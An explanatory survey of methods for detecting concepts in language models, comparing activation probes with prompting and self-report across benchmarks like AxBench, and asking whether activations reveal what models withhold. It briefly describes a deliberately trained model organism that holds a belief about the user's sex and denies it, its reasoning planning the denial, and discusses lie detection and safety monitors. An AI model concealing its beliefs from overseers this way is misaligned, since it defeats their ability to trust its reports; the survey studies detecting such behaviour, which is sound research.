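# Detecting concepts that language models cannot or will not report

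## Reading a concept from a model's activations and asking about it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts, one piece at a time, the text that comes next. People who build or study these programs often need to know whether some property is present in a passage or in a model's processing of it. The property may be a topic, such as cooking, or something less tangible, such as a belief about the user or an intention to deceive. Researchers call this task concept detection. If they have white-box access, they can examine the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) or the numbers it computes while running, and look for the concept there. If they have black-box access, they can see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they judge from the text or ask the model.

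Asking a model about a concept takes less work than reading the concept from its activations, and for many concepts it is good enough. The main argument for reading activations is that they may reveal what a model knows, intends or suspects but does not say. The experiments people usually cite for this argument support it less directly than one might expect.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part processes each token separately. Researchers call the running total at each token the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring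 and Control* (2025) describes it as a channel that components at different layers share. Activations are the vectors a model computes at each layer and token.

The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so even counting only one vector per layer, it computes about 131,000 activations for every token it reads. After the last layer, it converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. The logits give the probabilities of the next token, but a reader sees only the token the model outputs.

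### From an activation to a score

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes for image networks and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a model, because they take measurements without changing the model. No layer can hold more information about the input than the layer before it, yet probes do better on deeper layers because those layers rearrange the information into a form that a simple classifier can use. So a successful probe for a concept in the text shows that the model has made information already in the text easier to read. A fact about the model itself also depends on the weights, so the text alone may not contain it.

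The simplest way to get a score is difference-in-means. Take the activations at one layer for examples with the concept and for examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two averages, $h$ is a new activation, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A linear probe also uses a direction $w$, but it learns that direction, together with an offset $b$, by trying to classify the examples correctly:

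$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)]$, where $y$ is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest.

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. If a passage is about the bridge, that adds (2, 0) to its activation. If it is written like a travel guide, which is an unrelated property, that adds (4, 4). The first four passages below are training examples, and the fifth is new.

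| Passage | About the bridge? | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide to the bridge | yes | (6, 4) | 12 | 0.73 |
| Engineering report on the bridge | yes | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.73 |
| Travel guide to Lisbon | no | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.27 |
| Tax form | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Hotel menu | no | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.27 |

The two bridge passages average (4, 2) and the other two training passages average (2, 2), so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 0), which is exactly what the bridge contributes. It is still a mediocre detector, because the Lisbon guide scores 8 and the engineering report only 4. A linear probe learns the direction (1, −1), which cancels the travel-guide contribution. With $b = -1$, it gives $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ for both bridge passages and $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ for everything else. Further training would push these towards 1 and 0.

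Which direction is better depends on its use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) count the probe's behaviour in such cases as a defect, because its direction has turned away from the one the model uses to represent the concept. For true and false statements, they found that difference-in-means generalised to new datasets about as well as other probes did, and that its directions had more causal influence on the model's output. Someone who only wants to sort passages may still prefer the probe.

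A passage has many tokens, so a detector also needs a rule for combining their scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for detecting whether a conversation could lead to serious real-world consequences, using layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. Rules that used every token, such as a plain or weighted average, did best, and using the last token alone did consistently badly.

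Detectors are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table has two positives and three negatives, which make six pairs. Difference-in-means gives the positives scores of 12 and 4, and the negatives 8, 0 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly except 4 and 8, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The probe ranks all six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

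AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, so a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 on real-world test data. When the threshold allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model they prompted or fine-tuned for the task caught 55%.

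### What "prompting" means

Comparisons usually set probes against "prompting", and the word covers at least three procedures that can give very different results.

A researcher can give the passage to a second language model, an outside judge, and ask it whether the concept is present. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, calls this prompting. The judge may be another copy of the model under study. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, probed Llama-3.3-70B and also used it as one of their judges. It was still an outside judge because the question was about the conversation, and any competent reader could have answered it.

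Self-report is the answer that the model under study gives to a question about its own state, knowledge or conduct. In *Did you lie?*, for example, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) follow up a model's statement by asking it "did you lie in the last message?" A model that lied may lie again, and the question may also disturb the state it is about. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that numeric self-ratings do draw on internal states, but that the rating question shifts those states, so the rating is a poor guide to the model's state before the question.

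Another method is to ask the model the question and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of relying on the answer it gives. The self-report logit is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Suppose two models deny having lied, one with a probability of 60% and the other with 99.9%. Their self-report logits are about −0.4 and −6.9, so a detector can rank them even though both answer "no". This method requires the output probabilities, which a chat window does not show, but no activations.

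A model's confidence can help detect an intervention even when its answers do not. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal processing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on some trials, ran sham interventions on others, and asked the model whether anything had changed. The model gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so its answers separated real interventions from shams no better than chance (AUROC of exactly 0.500). Its confidence in that answer separated them with an AUROC of 0.647.

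Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, compared detection methods on a more practical task. They gave models forum posts whose writers wonder whether they behaved badly, added a hint from the user about the right verdict, and tried to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. For Qwen3-14B, asking the model gave an AUROC of 0.64. Using the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts gave 0.92, on the reasoning that a model that barely preferred the hinted verdict would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. A trained classifier with access to the model's activations reached 0.96. The log-probability gap is related to the self-report logit, but it comes from the model's verdict on the post rather than an answer about itself. Because it also works without a probe, comparing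 the classifier only with the 0.64 from asking would greatly overstate what activations add. The classifier also learned from labelled examples, which the other two methods did not use.

### Four kinds of concept

Results also depend on whether a reader could find the concept in the text and whether the model reports it. A concept is reportable if the model answers correctly when asked in plain words whether the concept is present.

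| | The model reports it | The model does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | A passage is a recipe for lentil soup. Asked whether it is about cooking, the model says yes. | Every worked example in a prompt has the first option as its correct answer. The model picks the first option again and gives some other reason. |
| Not visible in the text | A model gives a one-word answer to a quiz question. The word does not show whether it guessed. Asked, it correctly says that it did. | A model has concluded that its user is a woman. Nothing in its reply shows this, and it denies having any idea. |

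The example with the first option comes from experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field. It also reports mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own states, which is relevant to the quiz example. A model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

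For the case of the user's sex, Cooney and colleagues built a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model uses feminine endings for the speaker, but when asked whether it knows the user's sex, it says it has no information. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, states both the belief and the plan to deny it. The belief is therefore hidden from a judge who sees only the denial but not from one who reads the reasoning, so a concept can change cells depending on which text the judge gets.

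That lower right cell also combines two different failures. The model with the secret can report its belief but does not. Information about the altered processing did not appear in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answer, but nothing suggests that the model was withholding it.

The problem of getting at such knowledge goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good. A plan might fool the camera, and the part of the system that predicts the footage must then in some sense represent the tampering. Training the system to answer questions about cases that people can check may not help, because a system that reports what it knows and one that reports what a person would believe give the same answers on those cases. In *Discovering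 Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find this knowledge without human labels. They attached "yes" and "no" to each question and searched the activations for a direction that gave the two versions confident probabilities of truth adding up to one. This method answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers, and it stayed accurate when misleading examples lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the same conditions. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the method often learned to detect which word had been added.

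*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes went from diagnostic tools to active safety monitors. Yet most comparisons of probes with prompting use concepts from the upper left cell, like the soup recipe. In the study by McKenzie and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled the conversations and the researchers discarded those it labelled ambiguous, so a language model had already recognised every positive example from the text. Their probes used about a million times less compute than the language models they were compared with, but such a comparison cannot show that activations contain anything the text lacks. McKenzie and colleagues say it remains open whether some safety-critical states can be detected only from a model's internals. The case for white-box detection rests on the other cells, above all the lower right, where neither the text nor the model's own answer reveals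 the concept.

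## How labelled datasets come to hold concepts that models can name

To compare a probe with a prompted judge, researchers need passages with known labels, and the cheapest way to get labels is to have a person or a language model read the text. This method favours concepts that readers can see and name. The resulting datasets probably raise prompting's scores, but some evidence suggests they don't change which method scores higher.

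The AxBench benchmark illustrates this selection well because Wu and colleagues published the prompts they used at each step.

### How a concept gets into AxBench

Each concept in AxBench (Wu and colleagues' example is the Golden Gate Bridge) starts as a short phrase describing one feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features' meanings aren't chosen in advance, so a language model (mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini) reads text on which a feature is active and writes a description. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 of these descriptions for each of four layers, two in a Gemma model with about 2 billion weights and two in one with about 9 billion.

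From then on, the benchmark depends only on the phrase. If a feature tracks something that the labelling model could not put into words, the phrase describes something else, and the benchmark tests for that instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Test passages built from that description would be about scientists. Wu and colleagues themselves say that the descriptions are often skewed towards particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

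GPT-4o-mini then writes the positive examples. It first classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics. Next it answers instructions from existing collections, such as a question about why some people choose private schools, and works the concept into each answer. It is prompted to avoid copying words from the description if it can, and to include the concept even if the answer becomes less coherent. An answer about private schools might mention a class trip across the bridge.

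A positive label means that a language model was told to include the concept. This way of labelling works for the bridge, but not for a state of the model under study, such as Gemma's own doubt about an answer. GPT-4o-mini could write a passage that mentions doubt, but the passage could not make Gemma doubt its answer. Gemma's activations are recorded as it reads the finished passage, so a detector trained on them would learn what Gemma computes when it reads about doubt.

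The ordinary negatives are Gemma's usual answers to instructions, and every concept shares the same pool of them. The training set for a concept has 72 positives and 72 negatives, which differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives, while Gemma wrote the negatives. For a code concept, all the positives answer coding instructions, but only about 15% of the negatives do. A detector can separate positives from negatives by either difference without learning anything about the concept.

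The test set also contains hard negatives, which are meant to catch detectors that react to a word rather than to the concept. GPT-4o-mini lists up to ten words related to the concept, looks for an unrelated meaning of each, and writes passages using the word in that sense. For the bridge, it might write about the card game. It is instructed to return nothing if the concept is too broad or vague. One AxBench concept is "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and it is hard to think of words that would go with it. Detectors for concepts without their own vocabulary are therefore likely to be tested only on the easier negatives.

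Finally, GPT-4o-mini serves as the outside judge. It receives the phrase and a passage, explains whether the passage clearly incorporates the concept, and gives a score of 0, 1 or 2. The model that wrote the positives therefore also looks for the concept in them, using the same phrase, which should help prompting. The scoring scale probably hurts it, because three possible scores leave many pairs of passages tied, which is rare with a probe, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

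Some newer datasets make this selection explicitly. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. GPT-4o wrote pairs of sentences modelled on the structure of a sentence from an old book, with the concept present in only one of each pair. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Using the same structure for both sentences removes many of the accidental differences that AxBench allows. A prompted classifier then relabelled every sentence, and the researchers kept only pairs whose sentences received opposite labels.

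That classifier would score close to 100% as the prompting baseline, because it supplied the labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that a prompted classifier is a poor monitor because it can only infer a model's "thoughts" from its language, and they mention models that try to mislead. This is a sensible argument for probes, but their datasets cannot test it, because a language model assigned every label by reading the text.

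### Detection and steering gave different winners

The table gives the average AUROC over concepts for four of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested. Bag of words is a classifier that counts how often each word occurs in a passage and uses no language model.

| Method | Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.942 |
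| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Outside judge (prompting) | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 | 0.929 |
| Bag of words | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Activation methods led only slightly. Difference-in-means beat the judge by an average of 0.013, and in the last column the judge came first by 0.001. The judge doesn't use activations, so its score can vary between columns only because the concepts and passages vary. It ranged from 0.910 to 0.943, a spread of 0.033, so the choice of concepts affects the score more than the choice among the top methods.

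Counting words achieves about 94% of the best average score's improvement over chance (0.5). So for most of these concepts, a passage's vocabulary is nearly enough to predict its label. Some of this accuracy may be unrelated to the concept, since word counts can also distinguish GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's, or code from prose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method exploits statistical biases in model-written text.

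Text can show a concept that its vocabulary alone doesn't reveal. GPT-4o labelled the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues from their text, and probes did far better on them than a classifier based on word statistics.

Researchers still use AxBench to evaluate new methods. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses ten AxBench concepts and their hard negatives to test whether a method can distinguish a concept from closely related ones. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a new method that scores 0.937 on layer 20 of the smaller Gemma, compared with 0.921 for the prompted judge. Bag of words, which just counts words, scores 0.931 there, so the new method improves on it by 0.006.

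Activation methods outperform the judge by a wider margin when the concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to each test, so that only about 1% of passages were positive, and measured F1, which combines the share of positives that a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct. On layer 10 of the smaller Gemma, F1 fell from 0.918 to 0.711 for difference-in-means and from 0.854 to 0.444 for the judge. The judge's three-point scale may be part of the reason. If the judge gives the top score to only 2% of the added negatives, it produces 72 false positives against about 36 true positives, and there is no higher threshold that would exclude them.

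Prompting did win AxBench's other test, steering, where the aim is to make Gemma include a concept in its answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and combined these into a score from 0 to 2. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best method that works on activations, 0.239 for difference-in-means and 0.098 for the linear probe.

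The selection of concepts affects the steering test more directly. When Gemma is steered by prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt that tells it to bring up the concept even where it seems out of place. Nearly the same instruction produced the positive examples, so every concept in AxBench is one that a language model could include when told to, which is also what the steering test rewards.

### Raising a score and changing a ranking

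One could object to data like AxBench's on two grounds: that they raise prompting's score, and that they change which method ranks first.

The first is hard to deny. A judge needs a question in words and a passage that contains the answer, and the pipeline supplies both for every concept. The second also assumes that prompting leads on the selected concepts and that its performance would drop more than that of activation methods if other concepts were added. In AxBench's detection test, prompting did not lead on average, so selection cannot have given it a false lead. At most, selection made the activation methods' lead look smaller than it would be on a broader set.

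An invented example shows when a ranking would reverse. Suppose prompting has an average AUROC of 0.96 on reportable concepts and 0.55 on unreportable ones, while a probe has 0.92 and 0.75. If a share $r$ of the concepts in a benchmark is reportable, prompting ranks first when

$$0.96r + 0.55(1-r) > 0.92r + 0.75(1-r)$$

which simplifies to $0.24r > 0.20$, or $r > 0.83$.

| Share of reportable concepts | Prompting (invented) | Probe (invented) | Ranks first |
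|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.960 | 0.920 | Prompting |
| 90% | 0.919 | 0.903 | Prompting |
| 70% | 0.837 | 0.869 | Probe |
| 50% | 0.755 | 0.835 | Probe |
| 0% | 0.550 | 0.750 | Probe |

Changing the share of reportable concepts in a benchmark from 90% to 70% would reverse which method scores better. Someone who saw only the results at 90% could not tell that the ranking depends on this share.

The result depends heavily on the probe's score of 0.75 on unreportable concepts. If the probe scored 0.60 on them, prompting would rank first whenever more than about 56% of concepts were reportable. If the probe also scored 0.55, prompting would rank first for any mixture that contained some reportable concepts. If the scores on reportable concepts were instead AxBench's averages, 0.929 for the judge and 0.940 for the probe, prompting would never rank first as long as the probe did at least as well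 on the unreportable ones.

By definition, asking a model works well on reportable concepts and badly on the rest, so there is also some circularity here. AxBench's judge is a different model from the one under study, which reduces the circularity slightly. The probe's score on unreportable concepts would be more informative, but measuring it requires labelled examples of those concepts, which a pipeline like AxBench's does not produce.

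### Comparisons with other sources of labels

If prompting came out ahead because the labels were visible in the text, it should do best where a reader can see the label and fall behind where a reader cannot. Tillman and Mossing (2025), working at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o, used data of both kinds in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Experts labelled one set of passages for harassment and violence, and a collection of film reviews came with labels for positive or negative sentiment. A reader can find all of these in the text.

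Their other task was to tell whether GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly. They sampled five answers to each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and used an answer key to label each answer right or wrong. They kept only the questions whose five answers were all right or all wrong. A reader without the relevant knowledge could not work out the label from the question and answer.

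As a prompting baseline, Tillman and Mossing asked GPT-4o about each passage and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". This baseline was strong on harassment, violence and sentiment, though probes could beat it given enough training examples. On the factual answers, every kind of probe did substantially better than prompting.

This fits the selection argument but supports it less than it appears to. The SimpleQA questions were chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4o. That may put prompting at a disadvantage, because a model that gets a question wrong every time may well also be wrong about whether its answer is right. The probes could train on thousands of labelled answers, so they may have learned which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong. A classifier trained on the text alone might learn this too, but the comparison does not include one. Tillman and Mossing also say that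 their scores for prompting are likely too low, since they put little effort into the wording and did not let the model reason before answering.

They also combined the two approaches in what they call prompted probing. They asked the model the question and trained a probe on its activations at the last token, just before it would answer. In a later summary, Tillman and Mossing say that this works better than either asking or probing alone, and that it did especially well when labels were scarce. Their explanation is that the question makes the model gather the relevant information in one place, where the probe can find it. The probe can then use that information even when the model's yes-or-no answer reflects it poorly. The method still requires someone to name the concept first.

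*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that prompting works best when the label can be determined from the text. The study used sentences from annual reports, sustainability reports and news articles. Expert annotators had marked whether each sentence concerned environmental, social or governance matters, with 2,000 sentences for each topic. The sentence and the annotators' rubric contained everything needed for the label, so prompting should have done well.

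The models' answers were fairly accurate, but probes did better in all 12 combinations of four models and three topics. On the same test sentences, the probes' AUROC was higher by 0.046 on average and their accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. The accuracy difference was statistically significant in nine of the 12 cases. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the models do not show in their answers.

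The other baselines suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the probe beat the models' own answers because it was trained on labelled examples. A classifier based on weighted counts of words and word pairs was also trained on labelled examples, and it beat the answers on two of the three topics, even though word counts cannot reveal anything hidden inside a model. It reached an AUROC of 0.943 for social matters, against 0.860 to 0.937 for the answers, and 0.894 for governance, against 0.830 to 0.861. The answers did better on environmental matters. The word classifier was scored on all 2,000 sentences and the answers on 500 of them, so small differences mean little.

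The probes probably learned how these annotators applied the labels. Whether a sentence about executive pay counts as governance is partly a matter of convention, and a model that sees only a definition has to guess. Model size did not help much. Gemma-4-31B, the largest of the four models, had the lowest accuracy when asked about governance (0.756), while the much smaller Qwen-3-8B had 0.842. With 250 labelled sentences, the probe matched the accuracy of the model's own answer in 11 of the 12 cases.

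Tillman and Mossing tried to close this gap by adding labelled examples to the prompt, but this did not help. They added up to 32 examples, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the answers worse. They suggest that the long passages may have been a problem, and that better prompts or other data might give a different result.

### Labels that a reader cannot see

The 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected vary much more in this respect. The researchers tested whether probes built on sparse autoencoder features beat ordinary probes, using up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and making the task harder with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. On the whole, the sparse autoencoder probes did not beat the ordinary ones. The study compared probes with other probes rather than with prompting, so it doesn't show whether probing or prompting works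 better. Its datasets do, however, provide examples of labels unlike AxBench's.

One of the tasks is to say whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", which anyone can check by reading it. Another is to identify an athlete's sport from a name, such as Jimmy Butler. The name does not contain the answer, but a model that knows the athlete can probably supply it, so the model may be able to report a concept that isn't visible in the text. A third is to say whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. An editor decided that, and neither the headline nor general knowledge is enough to determine the answer. A probe could still learn which subjects tend to make the front page, but so could a classifier that reads only the words.

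Text can also accidentally reveal labels that come from outside it. In one dataset that separates human writing from ChatGPT's, a single feature that responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Anyone who assumed this label was hard to detect from the text could have mistaken the result for evidence that the model internally represents authorship.

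Using language models to check the labels would again select for cases that models can judge well. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority verdict disagreed with the original label for 25% of the sentences. Many of the labels were probably wrong, since native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check. But keeping only the sentences on which the models agree with the label would remove the errors along with any sentences that the models misjudge, which are the ones on which prompting would fail.

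### What visible labels do for probes

Selection helps probes as well. The quality of a difference-in-means direction depends on the examples used to compute it, and those in which a model deliberately included the concept are about as clear as they can be. A probe can also rely on telltale words, as a word counter does. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" sentences into French, the AUROC of a feature that had detected the phrase fell from 0.99 to 0.64, apparently because the feature had been responding to the English words.

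Probes also have more trouble with concepts that are easy to name but have no vocabulary of their own. In *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of named concepts, the hard ones include causation, contrast and hedging. If probe and prompting scores fall about equally as concepts become harder to see in text, selection inflates both scores without changing their ranking. The invented example assumed that the score falls by 0.41 for prompting and only 0.17 for the probe, and that assumption needs evidence.

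This matters little for many practical purposes. A company that wants to catch harassment or dangerous requests is looking for things a reader could find, and it cares how many it catches and what that costs. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found that probes with about 100 training examples per class could match or beat prompting at tracking persuasion in conversations. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* made fewer errors than prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain lowered the error rate further, though with wide error bars. A dataset whose labels can be judged from the text is the right test for this kind of monitor, and the lower cost alone justifies using activations.

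A dataset labelled by reading the text is the wrong test for the claim that activations reveal what a model does not say. Testing that claim requires labels from another source, such as an answer key or an instruction to the model. For example, researchers build some datasets by telling a model to lie, although it is uncertain how well detectors trained on these datasets detect lies that nobody requested. Even with independent labels, the comparison needs a control that uses only the text, because the text can unintentionally reveal the label.

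### Reportability as a measured quantity

No published study seems to have measured how the scores of different detection methods change with how reportable a concept is. AxBench has scores for hundreds of concepts, so one could start by sorting these by reportability. Reportability would have to be measured separately from the judge's own score, for example by asking Gemma about each concept on passages that play no part in the comparison. If the judge's score were used, prompting would look bad on the lowest group whatever the reason for its failures. Even with a separate measure, nearly all the concepts would probably turn out to be reportable, because the pipeline had already removed most of the others.

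It may be possible to measure how readily a model can name a concept without asking the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an activation would, on average over many contexts, raise the probability that the model says a given word, either immediately or later. This identifies representations that the model is ready to put into words, and most of a model's features were found to lie outside this set. Researchers could place concepts on this scale and plot the scores of a probe and a judge against it. The method works best for single-token concepts, which is a serious restriction for studying something like an intention to deceive. For the concepts that the model is least ready to put into words, researchers would still need labels that did not come from reading the text.

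## When activations tell more than the text does

A model computes its activations from its weights and the text it has read. Write $T$ for the text, $\theta$ for the weights and $h$ for the activations. Then

$$h = f(T, \theta)$$

where $f$ is the fixed procedure for running the model. $T$ has to include everything the model has read so far, including any hidden instructions and its own earlier output. Models usually choose their words partly at random, but each chosen word becomes part of the text, so the equation still holds.

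Someone with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power can therefore work out the activations, and learns nothing from being given them. Activations are useful to people who don't know what the weights encode or lack the computing power to work it out.

### What the weights can add

Let $Y$ be the label that a detector should predict. Information theory writes $I(Y; A \mid B)$ for the amount by which learning $A$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $B$. Two facts follow from the equation above:

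$$I(Y; h \mid T, \theta) = 0, \qquad I(Y; h \mid T) \le I(Y; \theta \mid T)$$

The equality restates the point about a reader who has both the text and the weights. The inequality is about a reader who has only the text. Once the text is fixed, the activations depend only on the weights, so they can't give this reader more information about the label than the weights would. If the label is whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", it depends on the sentence alone, so both sides of the inequality are zero.

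The equation assumes that nobody alters the activations while the model runs. In one experiment in *current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers weakly pushed a model's activations towards the concept of a pirate. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, but an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) did. The push was a third input to the calculation, and it left almost no trace in the text.

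### Labels that differ between models and labels that take work

Activations are most clearly useful when the correct label differs between models on identical text. Suppose one copy of a model has learned that a woman named Maria Silva likes the board game mancala, and another copy has learned that she likes chess. Both read "My name is Maria Silva". A judge that sees only this sentence must give the same answer when asked which game each copy associates with her, so it's wrong about at least one of them. The same problem arises when two differently trained models give identical denials and only one is lying.

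If every text in a test appears equally often with a positive and a negative label, a judge that reads only the text gives the positives and negatives the same scores, so its AUROC is 0.5 however capable it is. A detector that reads activations can do better, but is not guaranteed to.

Activations can also help when the text determines the label but working it out takes a lot of work. Suppose a clause on page 300 of a contract contradicts one on page 2. If a model has already processed the contract, its activations may represent the contradiction, and a small probe could detect it without processing all 300 pages. The activations contain no information that the contract lacks, so a sufficiently patient reader would reach the same answer. The probe can detect the contradiction only if the model compared the two clauses.

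Facts about the world, such as which sport Jimmy Butler plays, fall somewhere in between, since they are the same for every model but not every reader knows them. The activations of a model that has learned about basketball may help someone who has never heard of Butler. They are of little use to a second model that has learned as much about basketball, because it can name his sport without them. Many tests of activation-reading methods have used such facts.

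### The same questions without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that describe activations in words. In these methods, a target model reads a text, and a verbalizer model then answers a question using the target's activations, without seeing the text. Li and colleagues define privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access.

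They tested two methods. Patchscopes requires no training. It pastes the activation at the last token of the target's text into the verbalizer's processing of a prompt such as "The official currency of x", in place of the x. It does this once for each of the verbalizer's layers and counts as correct if any output contains the answer, so it gets 32 attempts with a 32-layer model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions from the activations of all the tokens at one layer, and gives a single answer.

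The questions came from a standard set of tasks called feature extraction. A typical task is to name New Zealand's currency given a fragment of text about the country's fifty-cent coin. Others are to name the country a dish comes from, an athlete's sport or position, the company behind a product, or the constellation a star belongs to. Earlier work had treated success on these tasks as evidence that a method reads what is inside the target.

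Li and colleagues added a control in which the model received only the text and the question. The target, the verbalizer and the control all started from the same model, so they had much the same knowledge. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
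| LIT | Activations of all tokens at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of the last token | 0.38 | 0.27 |

These accuracies are averages over the six tasks, and neither method's average beat the control's. LIT scored higher than the control on some tasks, such as athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), and lower on others, such as the origins of dishes (0.45 against 0.58). LIT's training teaches it to answer briefly, which helps when only 20 tokens count, so I would not read much into its wins. Patchscopes was also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same calculations one after another instead of in parallel, its average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

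The control reader does as well as LIT without any access to the target, so these tasks can't establish whether LIT uses information from the target.

### Rebuilding the text from the activations

The verbalizers never saw the text, so they must have got some information from the activations. They may have recovered the text and then answered from their own knowledge, a shortcut that later researchers call text inversion. To test whether this was feasible, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15.

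The reconstruction was nearly perfect with the activations of all tokens, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. With a single activation, it scored 13 at best, though it often preserved the structure of the sentence. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With reconstructions from all tokens, it averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as LIT. With reconstructions from one activation, it averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, which combined attempts over many layers. Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 when limited to one layer on each side.

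Li and colleagues think the reconstructed text is unlikely to contain traces of the target's own knowledge, because they trained the reconstruction models only to reproduce the input exactly, and when given all the activations, the models produce text almost identical to the input. The experiment shows that text inversion would be enough to explain LIT's scores, though it doesn't prove that LIT works that way.

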